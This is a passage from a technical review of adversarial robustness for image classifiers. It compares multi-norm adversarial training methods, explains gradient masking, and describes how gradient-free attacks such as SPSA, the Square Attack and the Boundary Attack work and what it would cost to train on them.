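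The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at radii of 8/255 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1). All of them use the same small network, a ResNet-18, trained from scratch. The RAMP figures come from Jiang and Singh and the others from Croce and Hein. Because the two groups used different hardware, the table gives the time per pass relative to extreme-norm training on the same machine.

| Training method | Union accuracy (%) | Relative cost |
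|---|---|---|
| One of three norms at random | 40.4 | 1.0 |
| "Avg" | 40.1 | 3.0 |
| "Max" | 44.0 | 2.9 |
| MSD | 43.9 | 1.9 |
| Extreme norms | 42.4 | 1.0 |
| RAMP | 44.6 | 2.0 |

RAMP's 0.6-point lead over "max" is no larger than the variation between training runs. Its advantage over extreme-norm training is clearer and holds for large networks. Fine-tuning the WideResNet-70-16 with RAMP gave 53.3% union accuracy, compared with 51.6% for extreme-norm fine-tuning, but took about twice as long per pass. On ImageNet, at the radii given above, RAMP reached 29.1%.

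Jiang and Singh also tested an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, far beyond the 0.6 that the geometric rule covers. Extreme-norm training then reached only 25.5% union accuracy, compared with 35.6% for "max" and 37.1% for RAMP, which switches to the two norms with the largest balls. Whether a trainer can leave out the ℓ2 attack therefore depends on the chosen radii.

Croce and Hein tested their CIFAR-10 networks only with first-order attacks, whereas Jiang and Singh used the full AutoAttack, including Square Attack. Jiang and Singh report 51.6% for extreme-norm fine-tuning, which is no lower than Croce and Hein's 51.2%, so there is again no sign of masking on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they report 23.4% for extreme-norm fine-tuning of the best network, down from the original 26.7%, and the drop is entirely in ℓ1. The extra attacks or differences in the fine-tuning may have caused it.

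The 53.3% from 2024 still appears to be the highest union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at these radii. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to RAMP and reports the best results so far for a ResNet-18, but it uses two other sets of radii, (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12).

Robust CurveMoE, which Zhang and Wang published in August 2026, uses several sets of weights instead of one. The trainer first produces one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then connects their weights w₁ and w∞ by a curve:

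w(t) = (1 − t)² · w₁ + 2t(1 − t) · b + t² · w∞

Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives a complete network. Training adjusts only b, using MSD attacks, until the networks along the curve resist attacks under all three norms reasonably well. Four of these networks, chosen for their accuracy on clean images and under attack in each norm, supply alternative versions of three layers. For each image, a small router at each of these layers picks which version to use.

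On CIFAR-100, at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, this gave 18.23% union accuracy, against 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at radii of 4/255, 2 and 75, it gave 39.65%, against 35.84%. Using five such layers instead of three raised the figures to 19.45% and 42.93%. The method takes a lot of compute. For CIFAR-100, it needs 150 passes for each of the two starting networks, 50 for the curve and 50 for the final network, and Zhang and Wang report a training time of 14.6 hours for the three-layer version.

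These union accuracies are too high. Zhang and Wang also ran an ℓ∞ attack that steers the router towards the version specialised for ℓ1 and makes that version fail. It reduced accuracy to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any single permitted attack, so if this attack used the standard ℓ∞ radius, the lead over MSD on CIFAR-100 disappears. AutoAttack probably missed these perturbations because the router makes an all-or-nothing choice. A small change to the image usually does not affect that choice, so the gradient of the classification loss gives no direction for changing it. The thresholds on MNIST pose a similar problem, but here a first-order attack can succeed if it also follows the router's scores.

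### What weak training attacks explain

On MNIST, weak or badly combined training attacks caused much of the failure. With gradient-based training, union accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 20.3% for the "max" network of Maini and colleagues to 57.5% for the best fine-tuned network of Croce and Hein. Separate networks for each norm reached 90.0% against ℓ∞, 77.2% against ℓ1 and 70.7% against ℓ2, so a single network could have reached at most 70.7%, about 13 points more than the best result.

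Better attacks have not removed the loss of ℓ∞ robustness. The best fine-tuned network kept 61.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 90.0% for the specialist. As in the 2019 experiment, the cause may be a real conflict between the norms or poor training, and the later results do not show which.

On CIFAR-10, the remaining shortfall is small for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, which reaches 44.6% against a ceiling of 48.1%. It is larger for the WideResNet-70-16, which reaches 53.3% against a ceiling of 65.6%, but that network was only briefly fine-tuned against several norms.

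The 2019 failure therefore does not show that training must use gradient-free attacks or proofs, but gradient-free attacks still matter for testing. Without them, the "avg" network of Maini and colleagues would have seemed almost as robust to ℓ1 attacks as the MSD network. Even the 57.5% is only an upper bound, and MSD's 58.4% fell by almost ten points under a harder test.

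## How gradient-free attacks find adversarial examples

A gradient-free attack searches for adversarial examples without using the network's gradients. It need not be a black-box attack, in which the attacker can query the network but cannot see its weights, and so cannot compute its gradients. People who train or test their own network can compute them, but may still choose a gradient-free attack because the gradients could be misleading. Tramèr and Boneh had this use in mind.

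Transfer attacks are black-box attacks that use the gradients of a substitute network. The attacker trains the substitute to imitate the target, uses its gradients to alter an image, and tries the image on the target, but this often fails. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, tried to make a CIFAR-10 network return a particular wrong label. Transfer attacks succeeded in at most 11.5% of cases, while the gradient-free ZOO attack succeeded in about 97%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested a defence that cleans up each image with an extra network before classifying it. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75% under a transfer attack, but 0% when PGD was applied to the two networks as one. A defence may therefore resist a transfer attack only because the substitute imitates the target poorly.

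Gradient-free attacks differ in how much of the network's output they need. Score-based attacks use the numerical score for each class, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on an ImageNet classifier, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 and a random target label for each image. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label.

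### Estimating the gradient from scores

The oldest score-based attacks replace the true gradient with an estimate and then proceed much like a first-order attack. ZOO, the attack of Chen and colleagues, shifts one pixel at a time, up and down by a small step h, and measures how the loss f changes:

gᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. Each pixel value takes two queries, so one full gradient takes 1,568 queries on MNIST, 6,144 on CIFAR-10 (which has three colour values per pixel) and 536,406 on an ImageNet picture of 299 × 299 pixels. A first-order attack gets the same information from one backward pass through the network. ZOO therefore never computes a full gradient, and instead updates 128 randomly chosen values at a time. On ImageNet, it searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to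 fit the picture.

Other estimators shift all pixels at once in a random direction u:

g ≈ (1/n) · Σ [ f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ) ] / 2σ · uⱼ

The attack uses two queries to measure how steeply the loss rises along each of the n directions. The average of the directions, weighted by these slopes, approximates the gradient. In natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues used with σ = 0.001, the entries of each direction u are normally distributed random numbers. In simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues used with a step of 0.01, every entry is +1 or −1.

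Random directions do not remove the dependence on image size. In an image with d values, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so one measurement reveals very little. For n directions, a short calculation gives the approximate cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle:

cosine² ≈ n / (n + d)

Estimating the gradient from random directions takes about d directions, or 2d queries, to reach a cosine of 0.7 with the true gradient, where d is the number of values in the image. ZOO's formula needs as many queries for the whole gradient, but an attack that uses random directions can also work with a very poor estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate on images with 268,203 values, which gives a cosine of about 0.01. Their median attack made up for this by taking about 230 steps, each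 slightly more in the right direction than the wrong one.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ZO-AdaMM*, prove a similar dependence on the dimension d for a whole optimisation run. After a given number of steps, their error bound is roughly √d times that of the first-order version. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so the gradient-free method needs about d times as many steps to reach the same bound.

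SPSA and NES, which estimate gradients along random directions, beat ZOO, which estimates them pixel by pixel. Uesato and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with up to 300 steps of each method. With 256 difference estimates per step, the network's accuracy was 29% under SPSA, 30% under NES and 72% under ZOO. With 8,192 per step, it was 0% under both SPSA and NES and 10% under ZOO.

### Small steps on a flat surface

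These estimators help when the gradient is missing or hard to compute. JPEG compression, for example, has no usable gradient because it rounds values. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that compresses images before classifying them, and its accuracy was 15% under a transfer attack and 0% under SPSA. Changing the image still changed the scores, so SPSA could use the differences between them.

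The threshold filters that ℓ∞ training produces on MNIST are a harder case. Take the filter z = ReLU(1.34 · (x − 0.3)) at a black pixel, x = 0. ZOO's formula, applied to the filter's output, gives

[ ReLU(1.34 · (h − 0.3)) − ReLU(1.34 · (−h − 0.3)) ] / 2h = 0 for every h up to 0.3

The true gradient is also zero, so the attack's two queries provide no information. ZOO's step is 3,000 times too small to reach the threshold, SPSA's is 30 times too small, and with NES a pixel would have to move by 300 standard deviations to reach it. An attack that avoids gradients can therefore still fail against gradient masking.

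Using each query more efficiently does not help either when the estimated gradient is zero. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) rescales the estimated gradient using curvature information from the same queries, but rescaling leaves a zero gradient unchanged.

A larger step is an obvious remedy. With h = 1, ZOO's formula gives 0.938 / 2 = 0.469, and testing every MNIST pixel this way would take fewer than 1,600 queries. This test would miss pixels that matter only in combination, but it would show which single pixels raise the loss when they turn white.

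A larger step works badly with random directions because it moves all 784 pixels. Normally distributed noise with a typical ℓ2 length of 2, the attacker's whole budget, has a standard deviation of about 0.07 per pixel. A black pixel then has to rise by 4.2 standard deviations to cross the threshold, and only about one noisy copy in a hundred contains at least one pixel that does. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would push many pixels across, but its length would be about 8.4, so the attack would measure the network's response to images far outside the ball.

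An ℓ2 budget of radius 2 is large enough to raise 44 pixels just past 0.3, since each pixel uses about 0.09 of the squared budget of 4. The attack only has to concentrate the change on a few pixels.

### Random search with large changes: the Square Attack

The Square Attack does this without estimating a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, which proposes a random change and keeps it if the result is better. The quantity to reduce is the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Once the margin is negative, the network is wrong. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the attack works as follows:

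1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changed by +ε or −ε at random in every colour.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply that change to the whole square.
3. Query the network. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

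Each attempt takes one query. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or 7 × 7 pixels on CIFAR-10, and the attack halves this percentage eight times over 10,000 queries. It changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, except where that would take the pixel past black or white, so it avoids tiny changes that have no visible effect where the loss is flat.

The ℓ2 version has to share one perturbation budget among all pixels. It picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed budget on the other, along with any budget left unused because pixels were already fully black or white. The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign and fades around them, so a few pixels receive much more than an even share.

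Square changes work well against convolutional networks because a convolutional filter looks at a small square of neighbouring pixels, and a square change covers more of the filter's positions than the same number of scattered pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet network, the attack took an average of 401 queries with scattered pixels and independent signs, and 73 with squares of uniform sign.

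They also tested the masked MNIST case by running several gradient-free ℓ2 attacks, of up to 10,000 queries, on an ℓ∞-trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the network's remaining accuracy in per cent.

| ℓ2 attack | Radius 2 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6 | 69.2 | 57.6 |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8 | 36.0 | 12.7 |
| SignHunter | 95.9 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
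| SimBA | 87.6 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Bandits | 80.1 | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Square Attack | 16.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

SignHunter, SimBA and Bandits work without the network's gradients, but at radius 2 none was more effective than a single run of PGD. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which is 0.071 at radius 2 and 0.107 at radius 3. Both amounts are below the threshold, and the attack hardly works at any radius. SimBA uses random search, adding only a small change at each step. The Square Attack's 16.7% is close to the 14.0% that Tramèr and Boneh measured with the Boundary Attack on their own ℓ∞-trained network.

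Bandits fits the explanation less well. It estimates gradients from differences, guided by its earlier estimates and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. At radius 2.5 it was much stronger than a single run of PGD. A likely reason is that a larger budget lets some pixels move past 0.3, after which even small differences have an effect.

Large changes also help against other forms of masking. Clean logit pairing, which keeps the network's scores similar, and logit squeezing, which keeps them small, had 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy on MNIST under one run of ℓ∞ PGD. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce these accuracies to 4.1% and 5.0%. A single run of the Square Attack, with at most 20,000 queries, reduced them to 6.1% and 2.6%.

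### Starting from the far side of the boundary

Decision-based attacks have even less information, because the label usually stays the same when the image changes slightly. They avoid this problem by starting with an image that the network already misclassifies and moving it towards the original. This also avoids the flat region around a black pixel. If that pixel is white in the starting image, the filter is switched on with an output of 0.938, and lowering the pixel by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.134.

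The Boundary Attack, designed for ℓ2, starts from random noise or an image of another class. At each step it moves a little in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original image, then moves slightly closer. It keeps the new image only if the model still misclassifies it. In this way it follows the boundary between right and wrong labels to points closer to the original. The attack has no fixed radius, so Tramèr and Boneh counted a result as a success only if the final image was within the allowed distance of the original.

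The Pointwise Attack first adds black and white dots until the model mislabels the image. It then restores the changed pixels to their original values one at a time, keeping each restoration if the label stays wrong. It stops when it can't restore any more pixels. One pass over an MNIST image takes at most 784 queries. The pixels that remain changed are completely black or white, and the threshold filters let such changes through. On photographs, a small ℓ1 budget allows few such changes, and smaller changes to more pixels can be more effective.

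HopSkipJump, which its designers first called Boundary Attack++, estimates a direction from labels alone. A binary search between the original and a misclassified image finds a point x on the boundary. The attack then adds small random shifts and records +1 for each wrong label and −1 for each correct one:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuⱼ) · uⱼ

Here φ is the recorded +1 or −1, B is the number of shifts and δ is their size. The average points towards the misclassified side. The attack takes a large step in that direction, searches back towards the original input for a new boundary point, and repeats. Small shifts are useful at the boundary because they can change the label there.

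Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turn the labels into a quantity that varies smoothly. For a direction θ, they define the distance to the nearest wrong label:

D(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

A binary search finds D(θ), the distance from the original image to the decision boundary in direction θ, and a random-direction estimator then adjusts θ to shorten it. The shifts in θ are only 0.005, but D(θ) usually changes even where the scores around the original image are flat. The method also fooled a decision-tree classifier within 30,000 queries, even though the classifier's output is a step function with no useful gradient anywhere.

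### Rotations and translations

For some perturbation sets, the attacker can try every option. A rotation combined with a translation has only three parameters, which are the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The shifts alone give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. With angles in steps of 1°, there would be 61 × 49 = 2,989 transformed images. Testing them all would find any that the model misclassifies, even where the loss is flat, and could miss only those at angles between the steps. Tramèr and Boneh enumerated the transformations for testing, but for training they drew ten at random and kept the worst.

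An attack cannot try every possible combination of pixel changes. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could take only two values, there would be about 10²³⁶ images to test.

### Query counts by norm

The counts below come from the original papers and apply to undefended networks. "Targeted" means that the attacker chose which wrong label the network should give, which is harder than causing any error. The Square Attack and the methods of Ilyas and colleagues fix the radius in advance. The Boundary Attack keeps reducing the distance, so the table gives the average distance it reached.

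| Norm | Attack | Output used | Test | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Square Attack | scores | ImageNet, radius 0.05 | 31 to 197 on average |
| ℓ∞ | NES, targeted | scores | ImageNet, radius 0.05 | 11,550 (median) |
| ℓ∞ | Ilyas and colleagues, targeted | label | ImageNet, radius 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) |
| ℓ2 | Square Attack | scores | ImageNet, radius 5 | 377 to 1,100 on average |
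| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | label | ImageNet, distance 3.77 | 260,797 |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | label | CIFAR-10, distance 0.15 | 220,144 |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | label | MNIST, distance 1.11 | 143,357 |

Cheng and colleagues measured the Boundary Attack figures. On MNIST, their own method found adversarial examples closer to the original images than the Boundary Attack did, at an average distance of 1.05, using 51,683 queries.

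Robust networks take far more queries to attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at a radius of 0.3 by running the Square Attack 50 times with up to 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million per image. The network's accuracy under this attack was 88.25%, almost the same as the 88.13% under the best attack with full access to the network.

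In their 2019 experiments, Tramèr and Boneh used Boundary Attack++ as their gradient-free ℓ∞ attack, and it was weak. It left their ℓ2-trained network with 78.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while PGD reduced accuracy to 0.4%. Its failure against the ℓ∞-trained network was therefore poor evidence of robustness. The Square Attack result is much better evidence that ℓ∞ training on MNIST gives real ℓ∞ robustness.

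Uesato and colleagues found the same with SPSA on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, an ℓ∞-trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

Strong gradient-free attacks exist for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, although the ℓ2 Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images for one of the three undefended ImageNet networks. Gradient-free attacks are weakest for ℓ1. On photographs, both the Pointwise Attack and the ℓ1 version of the Square Attack can be much weaker than first-order attacks, so if a network masked its ℓ1 gradients, a gradient-free test could miss many adversarial examples.

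## The cost and limits of training on gradient-free attacks

Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks, warned that it could take a lot of computation, and did not try it for ℓp balls. Their suggestion changes only the inner step of adversarial training, where a gradient-free attack replaces PGD in the search for a harmful perturbation. In the outer step, the trainer still computes the loss on the perturbed image and updates the weights by backpropagation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that the result depends on how strong the training attack is.

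The threshold filters on MNIST show why this change could undo gradient masking. If ℓ2 PGD leaves a black pixel below the threshold of 0.3, the filter's output z is 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to any later weight that multiplies z is proportional to z, so it is also 0, and the update does not reduce the damage a white pixel would cause there. If a gradient-free attack turns the pixel white, z becomes positive and the loss rises. The later weight then has a nonzero gradient, so the update can reduce the white pixel's effect.

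The thresholds would also stop being a useful shortcut, because an attack that gets past them would raise the training loss. However, gradient-free training would not remove a real conflict between the norms.

### What it costs

The following figures are illustrative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and Tramèr and Boneh trained for 10 passes over them, so the trainer attacks an image 600,000 times. With 100 PGD steps per attack, this takes 60 million forward and backward passes through the network. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, the total equals 180 million forward passes. A gradient-free attack with 5,000 queries needs no backward passes, but takes 600,000 × 5,000 = 3 billion forward passes, about 17 times as much. In general:

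relative cost = queries per image / (3 × PGD steps per image)

The two methods use the same amount of compute at 300 queries per image. The factor of 17 becomes 25 if a backward pass takes only as much compute as one forward pass. The table covers different numbers of queries and norms, with the same number of queries for each norm.

| Queries per image | Comparable attack | Forward passes, one norm | Forward passes, three norms | Cost relative to 100 PGD steps |
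|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ten random tries | 6 million | 18 million | 0.03 |
| 300 | short random search | 180 million | 540 million | 1 |
| 5,000 | Square Attack, short run | 3 billion | 9 billion | 17 |
| 10,000 | Square Attack, usual run | 6 billion | 18 billion | 33 |
| 143,357 | Boundary Attack on MNIST | 86 billion | 258 billion | 478 |
| 204,800 | SPSA, 100 steps of 2,048 samples | 123 billion | 369 billion | 683 |

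The SPSA settings come from *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), which used them only for testing, on 1,000 images per dataset to limit computation. That test takes about 205 million queries per network, more than the entire PGD training run in this example.

Training could keep ℓ∞ PGD, which shows no sign of gradient masking on MNIST, and use gradient-free attacks only for ℓ1 and ℓ2. With 5,000 queries for each gradient-free attack, this would take about 14 times as much compute as Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy, which used 240 PGD steps per image.

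On MNIST, this takes a lot of computation but is possible. If a graphics processor handles 100,000 digits per second, 3 billion forward passes take a little over eight hours. CIFAR-10 is much harder, because Tramèr and Boneh trained a far larger network on about 10 million attacked images, using only 10 PGD steps for ℓ∞. An attack with 5,000 queries would take 167 times as much computation as those 10 steps.

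### Cheap attacks may teach nothing

Allowing fewer queries saves computation but may make the attack too weak to train on. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, considered training on the Square Attack and on RayS, a decision-based attack. They wanted perturbations that leave an image recognisable at a large ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, where gradient-based attacks on a robust network can make a frog look partly like a deer. They rejected both attacks because each needs 5,000 to 10,000 queries and becomes much weaker with fewer. Instead, they used a gradient-based attack with a penalty for visible changes.

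*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) shows that a network trained on too weak an attack can end up resisting little more than that kind of attack, although the training attack in this case used gradients. A network trained on single-step attacks kept 57% accuracy under another single-step attack, but only 3% under PGD and 8% under SPSA. A network trained on PGD at the same radius kept 39%, 38% and 36% under the three attacks.

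A longer search does not guarantee a better attack either. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA and PGD usually reach similarly harmful perturbations when gradients are not masked. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) gave SPSA 40 steps with a batch of 8,192, or about 330,000 queries per image. SPSA reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 64.9%, while PGD reduced it to 61.1%. The Square Attack is a better candidate. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 53.6%, compared with 56.6% for SPSA with 100 steps of 128 samples.

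### Points near the boundary

Adversarial training requires the perturbation with the highest loss, but many gradient-free attacks don't search for it. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) distinguishes attacks that increase the loss from attacks that follow the decision boundary to the point closest to the original image. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump belong to the second group.

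The loss at such a point is fairly low. If the right label and one wrong label share all the probability equally, the usual training loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, compared with 4.6 at a point where the right label has a probability of only 1%. The "max" strategy trains only on the perturbation with the highest loss, so it would always choose an ℓ∞ perturbation from PGD with a loss of 4.6 over an ℓ2 perturbation from the Boundary Attack with a loss of 0.69. The trainer would run the Boundary Attack and then discard its result. The "avg" strategy would train on both perturbations.

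Points near the boundary can still be useful for training. *A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes max-margin training, which adjusts the size of the perturbation for each image to increase the average distance to the boundary. A trainer could also continue the Square Attack after the model first mislabels an image, though this would take more queries.

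### Learning to defeat the search

First-order training on MNIST produced networks that resist PGD without being robust, and gradient-free training could fail in the same way. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a deliberately useless defence that stops two gradient-free attacks. It adds random noise to the image, so the decision boundary moves between queries and a decision-based attack cannot locate it. It also rounds the output probabilities to exactly 0 or 1, so small changes to the image do not change them and SPSA estimates a gradient of zero.

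A more elaborate defence also withstands the Square Attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) combines several gradient-masking networks into an ensemble with a random element. On CIFAR-10, one such ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack. The paper estimates that these ensembles have almost no accuracy under attacks designed for them.

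People built both defences on purpose, and an ordinary network cannot learn to add noise to its input. But it can learn to be so confident that its probabilities round to 0 or 1, which would lower the training loss under SPSA. A network trained on the Square Attack might learn to resist square patterns and little else, much as ℓ1 training on CIFAR-10 failed when the attack always changed about the same number of pixels. Anyone who trains on a gradient-free attack therefore has to test with a different one.

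### Rotations and translations

A network cannot learn to evade an exhaustive search, and for rotations and translations even a crude approximation works well. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10% of the image size. They tested 775 versions of each image, using a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles. Training on the full grid would have been far too slow, so they drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss.

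| Training | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| One random transformation per image | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |

The table gives accuracy under the grid search. Training on the worst of ten random transformations made the largest difference on ImageNet, where training on a single one had hardly helped. It also preserved accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, at 76.1%, whereas training on a single random transformation reduced it from 76.0% to 66.0%.

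First-order attacks would have been a poor substitute. Taking 200 gradient steps on the rotation angle and shifts left the standard CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while ten random tries left it with 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss and found many low peaks where a gradient attack can get stuck, and on MNIST they found large flat regions. This is the clearest case in which a gradient-free attack is both stronger than a first-order one and needs little enough compute to use in training.

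Engstrom and colleagues estimate that training on gradient-free attacks takes about six times as much compute as ordinary training, because each update uses ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the factor is four.

Trying ten random transformations is enough only when harmful ones are common. If 20% of the allowed transformations fool the network, a sample of ten includes at least one of them 89% of the time. If 1% do, the chance is about 10%. The method does not work for ℓp balls, because they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of three, and random points in them rarely fool even a weak network.

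Tramèr and Boneh combined the worst of ten tries with ℓ∞ PGD in their "max" strategy. The network reached 83.8% union accuracy on MNIST, against a ceiling of 91.4% set by separately trained networks, and 65.7% on CIFAR-10, against a ceiling of 71.0%. Training on several perturbation types can therefore include a gradient-free attack. Accuracy fell to 62.6% on MNIST and 56.0% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker applied a smaller rotation and smaller ℓ∞ noise to the same image.

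### Patches with searched locations

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image that the attacker may repaint completely. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) used gradients to choose the patch's colours and a gradient-free search to choose its position. After each gradient step, the attack tries moving the patch by two pixels, either in one random direction or in all four, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. The patches measured 8 × 8 pixels and had to stay out of the centre of the image.

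Rao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They first gave every attack 25 gradient steps. Because the search adds forward passes, they then compared attacks that each used 50 forward passes. The table gives percentage accuracy under an attack that searches in all four directions with many restarts.

| Patch position in training | CIFAR-10, 25 steps | CIFAR-10, 50 forward passes | GTSRB, 25 steps | GTSRB, 50 forward passes |
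|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no search | 36.7 | 64.3 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| Search in one direction | 37.2 | 37.2 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Search in four directions | 54.9 | 43.5 | 89.4 | 76.8 |

With 25 gradient steps each, searching in four directions helped on both datasets. With 50 forward passes each, the network trained without search did best on CIFAR-10, because all 50 passes went into improving the patch's colours. On GTSRB, the network trained with a search in one direction did best.

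The second comparison is biased towards training without a search because it doesn't count backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, training at random positions used the equivalent of 150 forward passes per attack, the search in one direction 100 and the search in four directions 70. The result still shows that gradient-free queries use computation that could go to gradient steps, and that they are not always the better use of it.

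### Attacks on a few pixels

Sparse attacks change only a few pixels, but can change each one by any amount. Their perturbation set is the ℓ0 ball, where the ℓ0 "norm" counts the changed pixels. These attacks resemble the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that get past the MNIST thresholds. Some strong sparse attacks are gradient-free.

*Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced a random search of this kind and tested it on MNIST using 10,000 queries with five restarts, while an older attack, CornerSearch, used 50,000 queries. CornerSearch starts by setting each pixel in turn to extreme colours. Colour images need eight per pixel, so this step takes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10 before the attack tries any combination of pixels. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced CornerSearch in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, but trained their robust networks on PGD₀, a gradient-based attack adapted to ℓ0.

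Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, trained a network on Sparse-RS, a gradient-free attack, with 20 iterations per image. They reported "trivial performance" and left the network out of their tables. They had found that Sparse-RS becomes much weaker below about 100 iterations. The comparison was harsh because they also gave the gradient-based attacks 20 iterations, each of which needs an additional backward pass. For the same computation, Sparse-RS could have had about 60 iterations, which is still fewer than 100. The experiment shows that a very short random search fails, but not what a search with thousands of queries would achieve.

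Their own attack, Sparse-PGD, uses gradients to choose both the pixels and their colours. Training on it gave much better results but did not remove the masking. In the table, the second column shows accuracy under whichever of Sparse-PGD's two versions lowered it more, and the third shows accuracy under Sparse-RS. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The CIFAR-100 figures come from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025).

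| Network | Under Sparse-PGD (%) | Under Sparse-RS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels: PGD₀ with TRADES | 27.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels: Sparse-PGD | 75.3 | 36.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels: Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 81.7 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels: Sparse-PGD | 56.8 | 41.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels: Sparse-PGD, modified training | 59.2 | 52.9 |

In every row, random search does more damage than the gradient-based attack. Zhong and Liu attribute this to the shape of the ℓ0 ball, because projecting a perturbation back into it can move the attack far from the gradient direction. Changes to gradient-based training narrowed the gap considerably. On CIFAR-100, they cut it from 15.2 points to 6.3 and lengthened training only from 4 hours 27 minutes to 4 hours 58 minutes. As on MNIST, better gradient-based training removed part of the masking with a small fraction of the computation that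 a long gradient-free search would need.

### The untested case

A limited literature search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no network trained on gradient-free attacks for the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, and none trained on SPSA, the Square Attack or the Boundary Attack for a single norm. Such training could plausibly avoid the masking on MNIST, but this is untested.

Computation alone does not explain this gap on MNIST, where a run with a few thousand queries per image is feasible. Multi steepest descent, which needs only gradients, may have made the experiment less attractive because it removed much of the masking with less computation than "max" training.

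Gradient-free training attacks are more necessary for models without useful gradients, such as ensembles of decision trees. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduces the Boundary Attack and presents it as applicable to machine-learning models in general. For trees, however, the outer step would also have to change, because a trainer cannot update them by backpropagation and would have to refit them on the perturbed inputs.

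### Ways to reduce the cost

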